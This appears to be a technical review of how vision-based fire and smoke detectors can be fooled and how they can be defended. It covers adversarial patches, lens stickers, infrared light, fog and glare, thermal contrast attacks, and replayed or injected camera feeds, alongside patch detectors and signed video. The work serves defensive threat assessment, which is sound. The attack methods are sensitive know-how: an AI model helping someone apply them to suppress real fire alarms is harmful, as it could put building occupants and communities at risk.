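An attacker with no access to the video can still change what the camera films. Researchers have used printed patterns to hide people from surveillance software, a sticker on the lens to hide stop signs, and infrared light to change how software classifies traffic signs. These experiments did not involve fire detectors, and their results are hard to transfer because nobody can attach a pattern to smoke. Cruder methods, such as covering the lens or showing the camera flames on a screen, require no knowledge of the CNN and are probably the more realistic threat to a fire alarm.

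### Designing a patch for many views

An attacker who edits a video file can set each pixel exactly. A printed patch gives much less control, because the camera may film it from the side, from far away or in poor light. Designers therefore optimise the patch for many views at once, a method called expectation over transformations. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, describe the aim in roughly this form:

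maximise over the patch: the average of Loss(picture with the transformed patch, correct labels).

The average covers many pictures and random changes to the patch, such as its angle, size and brightness. The software follows the gradient, as in an attack on a whole picture, but it changes only the patch's pixels and can change them by any amount.

Suppose patch A lowers a detector's score from 0.9 to 0.1 when the patch faces the camera but has no effect at three other angles. The average score is then 0.7. Patch B lowers the score to 0.4 at all four angles. The method selects patch B because its average is lower. Patch B is weaker from the front, but it keeps the score below a threshold of 0.5 from every angle.

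Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, applied this idea to people, who vary far more in appearance than the stop signs of earlier attacks. They ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians and pasted a patch onto the middle of each person it found. The software rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, changed its size, brightness and contrast at random, and added noise. It then adjusted the patch to reduce

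total loss = highest object score + penalty for unprintable colours + penalty for abrupt colour changes.

At a threshold of 0.4, the patch reduced recall from 100% to 26.46%. A patch of random noise reduced it only to 87.14%, so most of the effect came from the optimised pattern rather than from covering part of the body. Recall without a patch was 100% because the team used YOLOv2's own detections as the correct answers.

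These tests were digital, but the team also filmed people holding a printed patch about 40 cm wide. They found that it worked "quite well", but gave no success rate. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Researchers hack AI video analytics with color printout*, Van Ranst explains that the patch had to face the camera and that the method required access to the detector's weights. An attacker would have to make a new patch for each detector.

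### Why patches weaken outside the computer

Fine patterns on a patch blur together when the camera is farther away. Suppose a patch has alternating stripes with brightness values of 50 and 200, each one pixel wide in the picture. At twice the distance, each pixel covers two stripes and records their average, 125, so the stripes disappear. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by building patches from larger areas of uniform colour.

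They tested the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, 2 to 9 metres from the camera. The new patches usually worked better than the 2019 design, but their performance varied sharply between distances. When real people carried the patches, changes in position and angle usually made them ineffective. A digital version reduced the average precision of YOLOv2, the detector it was made for, to 16%, but the larger YOLOv5x still reached 78%. The team also tried physical patches on detectors they had not been made for, but considered the results too weak to report.

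Schack and colleagues examined the causes separately, using printed patches in a fixed indoor scene with a cup, a tennis racket and other objects. Their main patch was meant to suppress detections without touching any object. It worked better when it filled 30% of the picture's width than when it filled 12%. It still worked when turned about 40 degrees around two axes, but failed beyond 20 degrees around the third. In a digital test, the patch stopped hiding the tennis racket once the two were about 400 pixels apart.

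Lighting weakened the printed patch in ways that the digital tests did not reproduce. When the team fixed the camera's exposure and made the room too bright, the printed patch stopped working, while the digital patch worked at every brightness. Under coloured light, the printed patch also disrupted detection less, with YOLOv3 reaching an mAP of 0.40, compared with 0.14 in the closest digital imitation. Digital success rates can therefore greatly overstate the danger of a printed patch.

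Newer patterns do better on real surveillance cameras. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, covered clothing with a pattern optimised on moving 3D models of people. They filmed the wearers with a camera 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. YOLOv5n, whose weights the team had used to make the pattern, detected people in plain clothes in every frame. With the pattern, it often failed:

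| Movement | Frames with the person detected | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 8.7% | 0.21 |
| Turning | 17.6% | 0.25 |
| Swinging arms | 29.3% | 0.34 |
| Walking | 35.6% | 0.39 |
| Running | 15.8% | 0.26 |
| Sneaking | 7.5% | 0.18 |

Huang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5. The average score for a walking person was 0.39, so with a threshold of 0.25 the detector would probably have found that person in many more frames. If errors in consecutive frames were independent, a detector that required three detections in a row would need an average of 33 frames (1.3 seconds at 25 frames per second) to detect the walking person and about 1,650 frames (just over a minute) to detect the standing one.

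The true waits may be longer, because the team designed the pattern to make the detector miss many frames in a row. In a simulated street scene with YOLOv2, the longest run of missed frames in each video had a median of about 11 frames. The maximum was about 29, which is roughly a second at 25 frames per second. A few such gaps might be enough for someone to cross a camera's view undetected, but an attacker would have to hide a fire for minutes.

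The pattern's effect also depended on the detector. A version made for YOLOv2 reduced recall on digitally rendered people to 64% with YOLOv8n but only to 92% with YOLOv12n. In simulated night scenes, it raised the share of missed people from 31% to 79%.

### What carries over to smoke and flame

All these rates are for people or household objects. A person can wear a pattern that moves with them and covers much of their body. Smoke has no surface to hold a pattern, and flames would burn it, so an attacker has to put the pattern somewhere else in the scene.

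Patterns beside an object can in principle deceive a detector. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that could be placed anywhere in a picture and make a detector miss every object. It reports a drop in YOLO's mAP from 65.70% to 0.02%, but according to Schack and colleagues the original test was only digital. A fall in mAP also doesn't guarantee that a fire alarm would stay silent, because the detector might label the patch itself as "fire".

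A patch on a hillside would have to be very large to fill as much of the frame as the patches Schack and colleagues used, which were usually a quarter as wide as the picture. At a distance of 5 km, a frame that covers 30 degrees shows about 2.6 km of hillside, so the patch would have to be about 650 metres wide. A small patch close to the camera could fill the same part of the frame, but a lens focused on the horizon would blur it. If the camera turned, the patch would also be missing from most of the frames.

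A warehouse is a more plausible setting, because a wall or a stack of boxes can hold a large pattern near the place where a fire will start. A fixed camera and a fixed patch avoid the changes of angle and distance that weakened patches on people. Thys and colleagues expect a patch to work better in a target scene if it is optimised on footage of that scene. But smoke would drift in front of the pattern and fade it, and flames would cast bright, coloured, changing light on it. Overexposure and coloured light both weakened Schack and colleagues' patches, so the attack might fail just as the fire became dangerous.

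The closest test on smoke detectors is in WARP, where a pasted cloud almost never hid smoke. Ide and Yang chose a cloud because the abstract patterns used in most patch attacks would look out of place in a surveillance picture. They did not optimise the cloud, so the result is little evidence of how well an optimised one would work.

A triggering attack may work with an ordinary picture of a fire instead of an optimised pattern, because fire detectors learn from pictures of flames and smoke.

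### Patterns on the lens

A sticker on the lens stays in every frame, wherever the camera points. The standard example is from 2021, when Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, in *The Translucent Patch*, put a few blurred, coloured ovals on transparent film. Each pixel becomes a mixture of the scene and the sticker:

recorded value = (1 − α) × scene + α × sticker colour,

where α is the opacity, from 0 to 1. The team optimised the ovals to hide stop signs from YOLOv5 while leaving other road objects detectable. They used large ovals because nobody can align a sticker with individual pixels.

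In the physical test, a camera with the sticker filmed driving videos on a screen. Zolfi and colleagues report that the sticker hid 42.27% of stop signs while the detector still found nearly 80% of other objects. Elsewhere they describe the same 42.27% as a fall in average precision, which is a different measure. By either measure, the detector still found many of the signs.

Smoke may be harder to target than a stop sign, which always has the same shape and colours. But the film also reduces the contrast of whatever is behind it. If α is 0.3, smoke that was 12 levels brighter than the trees is only 8.4 levels brighter. The attacker also has fewer other detections to preserve, because many fire detectors have only two classes, fire and smoke. The main obstacle is that someone has to reach the lens or tamper with the camera before it is installed. A wildfire camera on a tall tower is harder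 to reach than a camera in a corridor.

### Infrared light

Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that projects infrared patterns onto traffic signs to make software misread them. The attack needed a model's scores but not its weights. Its success rate reached 100% in some real-world tests, including tests from a moving car.

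The attack requires a camera without an infrared filter, and it weakens as the surrounding light gets brighter. A filter would protect a fire camera by day, but ALERTCalifornia and Pano AI both use near-infrared images at night, so their cameras must let infrared light in then.

An attacker would still need a surface for the pattern. A traffic sign is flat, reflective and close to the light source, whereas a hillside several kilometres away would return very little light. A wall inside a dark building is a more plausible target, but the results on signs cannot be used to estimate how often a pattern there would hide smoke or imitate a flame. The team's defence, which reached an F-measure of up to 99%, does not transfer directly because they designed it for traffic signs, which have known outlines, and smoke has none.

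### Covers, glare, fog and screens

The simplest suppression attack is to block the camera's view. A fire detector that receives a uniformly dark picture should draw no boxes, which is also its normal output for a hillside without fire. Even a narrow obstruction can be enough, as when a transmission tower hid a fire from SmokeyNet. A guard is less likely to notice a blurred lens, which makes thin smoke fainter in the image much as a blur filter does.

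Glare also hides detail, by saturating the sensor. Shin, Noh and colleagues (2020) explain in *The System That Cried Wolf* that every sensor has a limit beyond which a stronger input no longer changes its output. A camera pixel at 255 can't get any brighter, so pale smoke can't brighten it. Zimmer and colleagues point out that dazzling a car's camera requires precise aim at a moving target. A fire camera usually stays in one place, which removes that difficulty, but a guard would probably notice a large white area in the picture. Glare could also trigger a false alarm, since detectors sometimes mistake sunlight and headlights for fire.

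Steam and theatrical fog scatter light much as smoke does, so a detector that relies on appearance may be unable to distinguish them reliably from smoke. A small cloud of fog could trigger an alarm, and a uniform veil of fog could hide a fire. If the veil blocked 70% of the light from the scene, a brightness difference of 12 levels would shrink to 3.6. The many false alarms from natural fog make it plausible that an attacker could trigger an alarm this way, but they don't show how often the attack would succeed. That would depend on the amount of fog, the light and the alarm threshold.

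In Chagger's experiments at BRE, recordings played on screens set off some real fire detectors. An attack in a building might therefore succeed against one product and fail against another. A screen would not work against a distant wildfire camera. At 5 km, one pixel of a 1,920-pixel-wide frame covering 30 degrees spans about 1.4 metres, so a screen one metre wide would not fill even one pixel.

Developers could train a detector to ignore flames inside a rectangular frame, but real fires also appear behind windows and in open doorways. One of the detectors in the BRE tests had already missed a real gas flame behind an aperture. More training of this kind might reduce false alarms from screens but increase missed fires.

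### Detecting a covered or altered lens

Camera software can detect tampering by comparing the current picture with earlier pictures of the same view. A covered lens makes the picture nearly uniform, a blurred lens weakens the edges of objects in the picture, and a turned camera shifts the position of fixed features such as a roofline. A wildfire camera that rotates as part of its normal operation needs a separate reference picture for each direction.

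Software could, for example, report tampering if the average response of the edge filter −1, 0, 1 over the whole picture fell below half its normal value for several minutes. The main weakness of this method is that thick smoke in front of the camera can look like a blurred lens. In the earlier example, smoke alone reduced the response from 570 to 180, which is less than half. The system should keep searching for fire after a tamper warning, and staff should treat the warning as a possible fire until someone has checked.

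Fog, rain, dirt and darkness also weaken edges, so a strict limit would produce frequent warnings that staff might begin to ignore. If the software updates its reference picture to follow the seasons, it may never warn about a lens that gets dirty slowly or that someone obscures in small steps, because the camera's image may never differ enough from the reference.

A translucent sticker is harder to detect than a cover because most edges in the picture remain visible. Checking whether the detector still finds familiar objects might not help, since Zolfi and colleagues optimised their sticker to preserve those detections. A better check would compare brightness and colour in each part of the picture over several days, because clouds and shadows move but a sticker's stain stays in place.

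### Thermal cameras and beam smoke detectors

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off and usually shows warmer ones as brighter. It does not need visible light, but the processing that turns the radiation into a picture creates other weaknesses. *The Heat is On*, another 2026 paper, by Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, describes such weaknesses, the main one involving contrast. Suppose a camera spreads its grey levels from 0 to 255 evenly over temperatures from 10 to 40°C. A spot 5 degrees warmer than its surroundings is then about 43 levels brighter. If a heat source at 200°C enters the view, the same levels have to cover 190 degrees, and the difference shrinks to about 7 levels.

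Commercial cameras use more complex methods, but Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that these methods can behave in the same way. The attack halved the mAP of pedestrian detectors. In driving tests, the detectors missed up to 100% of pedestrians, and attacks that created false obstacles succeeded up to 91% of the time. Some false objects appeared minutes after the heat source had gone, because the camera had included the source's heat in a periodic calibration. Changes to the image processing reduced the loss of mAP from 50% to 4%.

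The contrast attack would probably hide an open flame less well than a pedestrian, because a flame is very hot. A slowly warming pile of waste is easier to hide. The loss of contrast doesn't matter if the system raises alarms from measured temperatures rather than the adjusted picture. The calibration attack may also be less relevant to fire cameras. It affects cameras that recalibrate without closing a shutter, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues note that fixed industrial and surveillance cameras more often use a shutter.

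Shin and colleagues attacked optical beam smoke detectors, which send light across a large hall and raise an alarm when smoke reduces the amount that arrives. These detectors produce no picture, so the attack doesn't involve CNNs. The team interfered with the light to remotely suppress real alarms and trigger false ones. They demonstrated this on only two commercial detectors, from different manufacturers, but their survey of 16 products from eight companies suggests that the weakness is common. They also tested a countermeasure that recognised both attacks and still detected smoke.

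Part of the result applies to any detector on the same alarm wiring, though it gives no success rate for video detectors. With conventional wiring, the simpler type, each detector can signal only a fire or a fault. The control panel can't tell which detector on the circuit has the fault or what is wrong with it. If a camera used this connection to report a covered lens, staff would receive the same signal as for a broken wire. Addressable wiring can identify the device and the type of fault, but Shin and colleagues found that reporting an attack would still be difficult under current standards.

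### Finding patches in the picture

Some defences detect a patch and warn the operator without trying to remove it. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) relies on the fact that a patch often produces a dense cluster of strong responses in the first convolutional layer. The program keeps only the responses above a threshold, groups neighbouring ones into clusters, and repeats this with 20 different thresholds. A small neural network then classifies the picture as containing a patch or not, based on the number and spread of the clusters. Using many thresholds prevents an attacker from escaping detection by keeping the responses just below a single known one.

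The team compared SpaNN with three defences that mask parts of the picture. Themis covers areas with many strong responses and checks whether the detector's output changes. Jedi masks areas with unusually complex detail. ObjectSeeker covers large parts of the picture in turn and looks for objects that appear only when something else is covered. The table gives the share of clean and patched pictures that each method classified correctly, counting only patches that had fooled YOLOv2.

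| Pictures | Patches per object | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 1 | 90.2% | 87.9% | 68.9% | 67.4% |
| Pedestrians | 2 | 95.1% | 92.6% | 62.3% | 59.8% |
| Everyday objects | 1 | 86.1% | 80.5% | 65.2% | 57.6% |
| Everyday objects | 2 | 91.2% | 83.5% | 62.3% | 53.3% |

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also optimised patches to avoid SpaNN. As the patches got better at this, they became less effective against YOLOv2, and that effectiveness fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. This is encouraging, but an attacker may find a better compromise. Huang and colleagues tested their clothing against NAPGuard, another patch detector, which detects patches by their fine, artificial detail. It flagged an older pattern in 378 of 525 pictures and theirs in one, because they had smoothed the joins between repeated parts of the pattern.

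Trained defences are less accurate at recognising unfamiliar patches. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) used standard networks to extract features from pictures and trained simple classifiers to recognise patches. The classifiers were about 99% accurate when tested on the same patch they were trained on. When trained on one patch and tested on nine others, the best method reached 79.9% on one set of photographs and 76.9% on another. Image noise lowered these figures by 5 to 6 percentage points. Kumar and Agarwal warn that the high accuracy on familiar patches can give "a false sense of security".

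An accuracy of 80% is far too low for continuous use. If a fifth of clean pictures caused a warning, a camera taking one picture a minute would produce 288 false warnings a day. Kumar and Agarwal do not report how many of the errors were on clean pictures and how many on patched ones, so the real number could be higher or lower. Neither SpaNN nor their method removes the patch, so an operator who receives a warning still has to check whether there is a fire.

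### Would masking also remove the smoke?

ObjectSeeker is a certified defence, meaning that a proof rules out a successful attack under stated conditions. Suppose smoke rises on the left of a picture and a patch hangs on the right. If the software covers everything to the right of a vertical line between them, the rest of the picture shows the smoke but none of the patch. If the detector finds the smoke in this partial picture, no pattern on the patch can hide it.

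The patch's location is unknown, so the software tries many lines. Byrd Victorica and colleagues used 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines and covered the picture on each side of every line in turn, which gives 120 partial pictures. At YOLOv8n's speed, processing them would take about 1.5 seconds, too slow for live video.

This method works well for a small plume, because a line can usually separate the plume from a patch some distance away. The proof fails if the patch overlaps or surrounds the plume, or if the detector can't recognise the smoke without the covered part of the scene. The proof also assumes a single patch. With patches on both sides of the plume, every partial picture that contains the whole plume may also contain a patch. A lens sticker with several ovals causes the same problem. The 120 extra pictures also give a cloud or lamp more chances to cause a false alarm, so the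 system may need a higher threshold for those pictures.

Defences that mask only a suspicious area are more likely to hide small plumes. A mask 50 pixels wide would completely cover the 24 by 26 pixel plume from *Nemo*. Thin smoke has little fine detail, so a method like Jedi would probably not mistake it for a patch, but it might mask a bright, ragged flame. An attacker could also put a conspicuous pattern next to where smoke will appear, so that the defence masks both.

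The system can avoid this by searching both the original and the masked picture and raising an alarm if it finds fire in either. ObjectSeeker similarly keeps the original boxes and adds new ones. But this rule doesn't stop a triggering attack, because a false fire in the original picture still sets off the alarm. To stop that attack, the system would have to rely on the masked picture when the two results differ, and then a badly placed mask could keep the alarm from sounding for a real fire.

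## Replayed, injected and missing video

An attacker who controls the video feed can defeat the system without fooling the CNN. If the attacker replaces the live picture with yesterday's footage of a quiet hillside, even a perfect detector will find no fire, because the footage contains none. The system needs evidence that the video is live, that it comes from the right camera and that nobody has changed it. Cameras that sign their video can supply much of this evidence, and an industry standard for signing is close to completion. Nobody appears to have published a test of these attacks on a fire detector. The available measurements come from software that looks for unusual behaviour in surveillance video and from a camera in a car.

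### The route from camera to detector

In a typical building system, the camera compresses its video and sends it over a network to a recorder. The recorder stores the video and passes it to the computer that runs the detector. A guard's screen may receive the same stream. Without extra protection, none of these machines can verify that the video came from the camera. False video can enter on any link between the devices, inside the recorder, or through the software that manages the cameras.

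Some products, such as Bosch's AVIOTEC, run the detector inside the camera, so fake video that an attacker substitutes on the network never reaches the detector. A guard watching the fake video may still see no sign of fire and dismiss a correct alarm.

Sandia (2016), a US national laboratory, describes a project to take over the live feeds of three surveillance cameras and replay the same footage in a loop. In 2019 the security company Forescout replaced a camera's live feed with earlier footage, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Replace IP Camera Feed With Fake Footage*. The attack worked because the camera streamed its video unencrypted. Some devices did not support encrypted streaming, and others had it switched off. A search at the time found about 4.7 million devices that offered unencrypted streaming on the open internet.

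A flaw in camera management software can expose many cameras at once. *Turning Camera Surveillance on its Axis* describes flaws that the security company Claroty found in one such program in 2025. Feeds could be "hijacked, watched, and/or shut down" through these flaws. The program's maker issued updates and knew of no public attacks that used them.

Attackers break into real cameras in large numbers. SecurityWeek's *Threat Actor Hacks 14,000 IP Cameras in Ukraine and Russia* describes a campaign that took over more than 14,530 cameras between 17 June and 22 July 2026. Investigators could not establish why. The Dutch intelligence services warned that summer that Russian state actors were systematically spying through internet-connected cameras (AIVD's *Russian state actors are compromising IP cameras* (2026)). The intruders exploited default passwords and outdated software, and used the pictures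 to follow military transport, according to The Record's *NATO logistics, Ukrainian troops are top subjects of Russian camera hacks*. These accounts show that attackers can get the access needed to deceive an alarm, but not that anyone has done so, and none mentions replaced footage.

### Four ways to corrupt the feed

| Change to the video | Can it hide a fire? | Can it cause a false alarm? | What a comparison of frames finds |
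|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of a quiet scene | Yes, while the replay lasts | Not by itself | Natural movement, with a jump where the replay starts or repeats |
| Inserted frames showing fire | No | Yes | A sudden change, which may affect only a small area |
| Frozen or dropped frames | Yes, if the fire starts during the gap | Sometimes | No change, then a jump |
| Delay | It postpones the alarm | Not by itself | Nothing unusual |

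Comparing frames gives a detector little protection against replayed video. SmokeyNet compares each image with the one from a minute earlier, and during a replay both come from the same recording, with normal cloud and tree movement. Only the comparison that spans the switch from live to recorded video is unusual. Shadows may reveal footage from a different time of day, because the sun moves 15 degrees an hour, but footage from the same hour on the previous day has almost the same shadows.

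Temporal confirmation is just as weak against inserted frames. Five consecutive frames last a fifth of a second at 25 frames per second, and an attacker who can insert one frame can probably insert five. A network that uses the growth of smoke to detect fire will also raise a false alarm if the inserted frames come from a video of a real fire.

When video freezes, a false detection in one frame persists because every copy of that frame receives the same score. That single error is then enough to satisfy a three-frame rule and set off the alarm. Freezing can also hide a fire that is already in the picture from any detector that requires movement.

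The effect of dropped frames depends on how the software counts them. If it treats a missing frame as a frame without fire, losing every third frame stops a rule that requires fire in three consecutive frames from triggering an alarm, just as hiding the fire in every third frame does. Software that skips missing frames would still raise the alarm, slightly later.

Delayed video is real, complete and in the right order, so the detector still finds the fire, but late. Near Cherry Grove, Pano AI's camera gave Portland General Electric a half-hour lead, which a ten-minute delay would have cut to 20 minutes. If the video also plays too slowly, movement appears slower than it was. At a third of normal speed, a flame that flickers 10 times a second appears to flicker about 3.3 times a second, below the 5 to 10 Hz range that Çetin and colleagues recommend searching. Slow playback would not affect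 a detector that classifies each frame separately.

### What a disrupted connection does to anomaly detectors

Mumcu, Doshi and Yilmaz (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems*, measured the damage from a disrupted wireless connection. They first attacked the connection of a camera in their laboratory. The video slowed down, lost resolution or froze, and after the connection returned it ran fast until it had caught up. They then imitated these effects in two public collections of surveillance video and used the altered video to test three anomaly detectors, which are programs that flag anything unusual.

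These were not fire detectors. Two of them predict the next frame and measure how well the prediction fits, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / typical pixel error).

A typical error of 10 brightness levels gives a PSNR of 28, and an error of 2 levels gives 42. A low PSNR means something unexpected has happened. Slow, fast and blurred video all lowered the PSNR, causing false alarms. A frozen picture is very easy to predict, so the PSNR stayed steady and the scene looked normal.

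The main test used disruptions of 500 frames, or about 17 seconds. The video ran slowly for a third of that time, froze for a sixth and ran fast for the rest. The scores are AUC values:

| Detector | Video collection | AUC, normal video | AUC, disrupted video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Frame Prediction | Avenue | 0.85 | 0.684 |
| Future Frame Prediction | ShanghaiTech | 0.728 | 0.55 |
| MNAD | Avenue | 0.885 | 0.74 |
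| MOVAD | Avenue | 0.887 | 0.77 |

The disruption filled a large part of some test videos, one of which is only about 900 frames long. Over a normal day of camera footage, 17 seconds of disruption would hardly affect the average, but it could still cause a false alarm.

Smaller changes also lowered MNAD's score. Repeating one frame in every ten, which people would not notice, reduced it from 0.885 to 0.831, and repeating two reduced it to 0.819.

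In their main test, Mumcu and colleagues froze the video for less than three seconds. To test whether an attacker could hide an event, they lengthened the freeze in one video until it covered the unusual behaviour. The PSNR did not drop, so the detector did not report the event. A burglar might need only a short freeze, but a fire keeps burning, and the detector can find it once the picture returns. An attacker would therefore have to keep the video frozen for as long as the fire was to stay hidden.

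The loss in AUC doesn't apply to a CNN that examines single images, because such a network doesn't depend on the speed of the video. Low resolution would still blur thin smoke. A wildfire camera that sends one image a minute would probably lose no images in a 17-second disruption.

### Injecting part of a picture

In *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, Peri and Wool (2024) inserted false stop signs and red lights into the video from a car's camera. They replaced the whole frame, a horizontal stripe of it, or only a small patch around the sign. An ordinary sign detector then recognised the false signs.

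They also tested simple checks for such attacks. Some used the data that accompanies each frame, such as its number and time stamp, and others used the picture itself. One measured the average squared difference between consecutive frames, which is close to zero if somebody keeps sending the same image. Others looked for sudden changes in colour or points in the scene that no longer matched.

Together these checks easily detected a crude attack that repeatedly sent one fixed picture. The picture checks also worked well against other whole-frame replacements. On the team's own driving videos, the colour check separated frames with a false stop sign from normal ones without error. It was less accurate on stripes, and on a large public collection of driving videos neither picture check detected small patches better than chance.

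A patch containing early smoke would be even harder to detect this way, because a plume as small as the one from *Nemo* would barely change the overall colours. But these results come from uncompressed video, in which the pixels travel row by row. Most surveillance cameras send compressed video, where many frames store only the changes from other frames, so inserting a patch cleanly would require a different method.

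The test for identical frames also needs a carefully chosen limit. To save space, a video encoder may copy unchanged areas from the previous frame, so two genuine frames of a dark warehouse can be nearly identical. A strict limit would cause false warnings every night, while a loose one would miss a frozen picture to which an attacker had added a little noise.

### Forged fire footage

Researchers already make artificial pictures of smoke because labelled real ones are scarce. In *Generative AI for Enhanced Wildfire Detection*, Gaba (2025) pasted smoke of varying size, shape, colour and transparency onto smoke-free pictures from ALERTCalifornia's cameras. Gaba trained two networks to outline smoke using these labelled pictures, along with unlabelled real pictures to help them adapt. On real smoke, they reached a mean IoU of only 6.75 and 3.74 out of 100. A third network, also trained on labelled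 real pictures, reached 19.24.

Gaba thinks the main reason is that the artificial smoke stood out too clearly from its background. Attempts to make it more realistic with style transfer and two kinds of image generator left sharp edges, haze or other flaws. Estimating the transparency of each pixel gave better-looking results, but a person had to mark every plume by hand.

Gaba trained networks on artificial smoke and tested them on real smoke, whereas a forger needs a detector trained on real smoke to detect artificial smoke. The low scores therefore do not establish that forged smoke is too crude to fool a fire detector. Smoke that stands out too clearly may even be easier to detect. Muhammad and colleagues needed only a small pasted flame to get the label "fire". The score of 19.24 is also low despite the real training pictures, so part of the difficulty is outlining smoke at all.

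The flaws in Gaba's pictures might alert a guard who checks the alarm, but they are a poor guide to what a forger could make today, since the generators date from 2016 and 2017. An attacker could also use real footage of a fire elsewhere instead of generated images.

### Looking for traces of forgery

Forensic software looks for signs that someone has edited a video. In *Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras*, Tayfor, Rashid and colleagues (2025) review methods for finding deleted, duplicated, inserted and reordered frames. They found no more than three papers a year on surveillance footage in particular, so the evidence is limited.

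One method uses sensor pattern noise, a faint pattern that differs from camera to camera because no two sensors are exactly alike. In a test on 1,920 forged sequences made from 120 videos, it detected more than 98% of the forgeries and wrongly flagged no genuine video. Each forged sequence had been cropped and enlarged to remove something at the edge of the picture. The method could also help expose footage inserted from another camera. It cannot detect replayed footage, because earlier footage from the same camera has the correct pattern.

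Recognising generated video from its appearance alone is also unreliable. In the filtering study mentioned earlier, detectors of AI-generated images were vulnerable to small, calculated changes, though the study did not involve surveillance video. Verifying where the video came from avoids relying on whether the smoke looks real.

### Securing the connection

Transport Layer Security (TLS), which protects most websites, can also protect video on its way from the camera. The camera presents a certificate that links its identity to a cryptographic key, and the camera and the receiver agree on temporary secret keys. They use these keys to encrypt the video and add a short code to each piece of data. The code depends on the data, its position in the sequence and a secret key, so the receiver will detect if somebody on the network changes, repeats or removes a piece.

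ONVIF, an industry body whose standards let cameras and video software from different makers work together, has an add-on that lets the software set up TLS on a camera, as SecurityInformed reports. The protection TLS gives depends on the camera's keys. GCVE's vulnerability record *Milesight Cameras Use of Hard-coded Cryptographic Key* (2026) covers cameras that used default private keys. A key shared by many cameras can't identify which one sent the video, and anyone who obtains it may be able to impersonate them.

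TLS protects only one link at a time. The recorder decrypts the video, so an attacker who controls the recorder can replace the footage and send it to the detector over another secure connection.

### Signing video inside the camera

A signature made in the camera stays with the video across every link. ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026) describes this method for the common H.264 and H.265 video formats. The method uses a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. Changing even one value in the compressed data gives a completely different fingerprint.

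1. The camera divides the video into groups. Each begins with a complete picture, and the other frames in the group depend on it.
2. The camera calculates a hash for each frame. For every frame after the first, it combines two hashes: H(H(first frame), H(this frame)). This ties the frame to its group.
3. It lists the hashes and adds a counter, the start and end times, and the hash of the first frame of the previous group. The last item chains the groups together in order.
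4. It signs a hash of this whole record with a private key in secure hardware, and inserts the record and signature into the video.

The receiver uses the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. It first confirms through a chain of certificates that the key belongs to a genuine camera. Then it checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. It labels the video as authentic, authentic with missing parts, not signed, or not authentic.

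This catches most of the changes described so far. An inserted frame has no matching hash, a dropped frame leaves a hash unused, and a changed order breaks the chain. A common 256-bit hash adds only about 0.6% to a frame of 42 kilobits, the smaller of the two sizes in BRE's tests. To reduce even this, a camera may send one hash for the whole group instead of the list, but then the receiver can't tell which frame is missing or wrong.

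#### Using signatures in a live alarm

ONVIF intends video signing mainly for footage used as evidence after an incident. A fire alarm has to check signatures as the video arrives. It has to do this before the software decodes and shrinks the frames for the CNN, because a signature covers only the original compressed data.

The signature also arrives after the frames it covers. ONVIF recommends splitting any group longer than five seconds, so the oldest frame in a group may be more than five seconds old before the receiver can check it. The alarm can still go out at once, with a note that the check is in progress.

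An attacker can also remove the signatures, since the video plays normally without them. A sensible response is to keep searching unsigned video for fire, so that removing the signatures does not hide a real one, but to show any detection to a person and report the missing signatures as a fault. Signing would not stop false pictures if the system accepted unsigned ones without comment.

#### What is available now

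ONVIF published the first version of the specification in December 2024 and revised it in June 2026. According to the FAQ for ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on*, the programme for makers to certify their products is a release candidate, and ONVIF expects to finish it at the end of 2026. Some cameras can already sign video using their maker's own method. Axis' *Signed Video* explains how to turn signing on for a channel or a single stream, so a camera that supports signing does not necessarily sign its video.

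The standard covers only live video, which may exclude wildfire stations that send one still image a minute. The signing method used in some photo cameras might work for these stations too. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes Leica, Sony and Nikon cameras that sign each picture with a key in secure hardware. They follow the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a file. ONVIF and C2PA began working together in 2025, according to Security Today's *ONVIF, C2PA Announce Collaboration to Strengthen Trust in Digital Video* (2025).

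### Proving that the video is live

Yesterday's signed video still has valid signatures today. This is what users want for evidence in court, and ONVIF advises checking a certificate against the date of the recording instead of the current date. A fire alarm must also check that the signed end time is close to the receiver's own clock, say within 15 seconds, and that the counter goes up by one with each group. A replay of yesterday's video then fails immediately, and any delay longer than 15 seconds causes a warning.

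These rules depend on the camera's clock being accurate. If the clock runs a day fast, today's footage will look current tomorrow. A random challenge avoids this problem. The receiver sends the camera an unpredictable number, which the camera must include in its next signed record, so an earlier recording can't contain the right number. ONVIF's specification has no such challenge and relies on time stamps and the counter.

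Peri and Wool built a challenge for cameras that can't sign. Their software asks the camera to change the width of each frame by a few pixels, at random, and checks whether the next frame has the requested width. With eight possible widths, and either of the last two requests accepted because the camera sometimes reacts late, a false frame passes with a probability of

1 − (7/8)² ≈ 0.23.

If the result for each frame is independent, three false frames in a row all pass the check with a probability of about 0.013. At one frame per second, a replay that hides a fire for a minute would have to pass 60 times, which is practically impossible. The check therefore protects better against long attacks that suppress an alarm than against brief attacks that trigger a false one.

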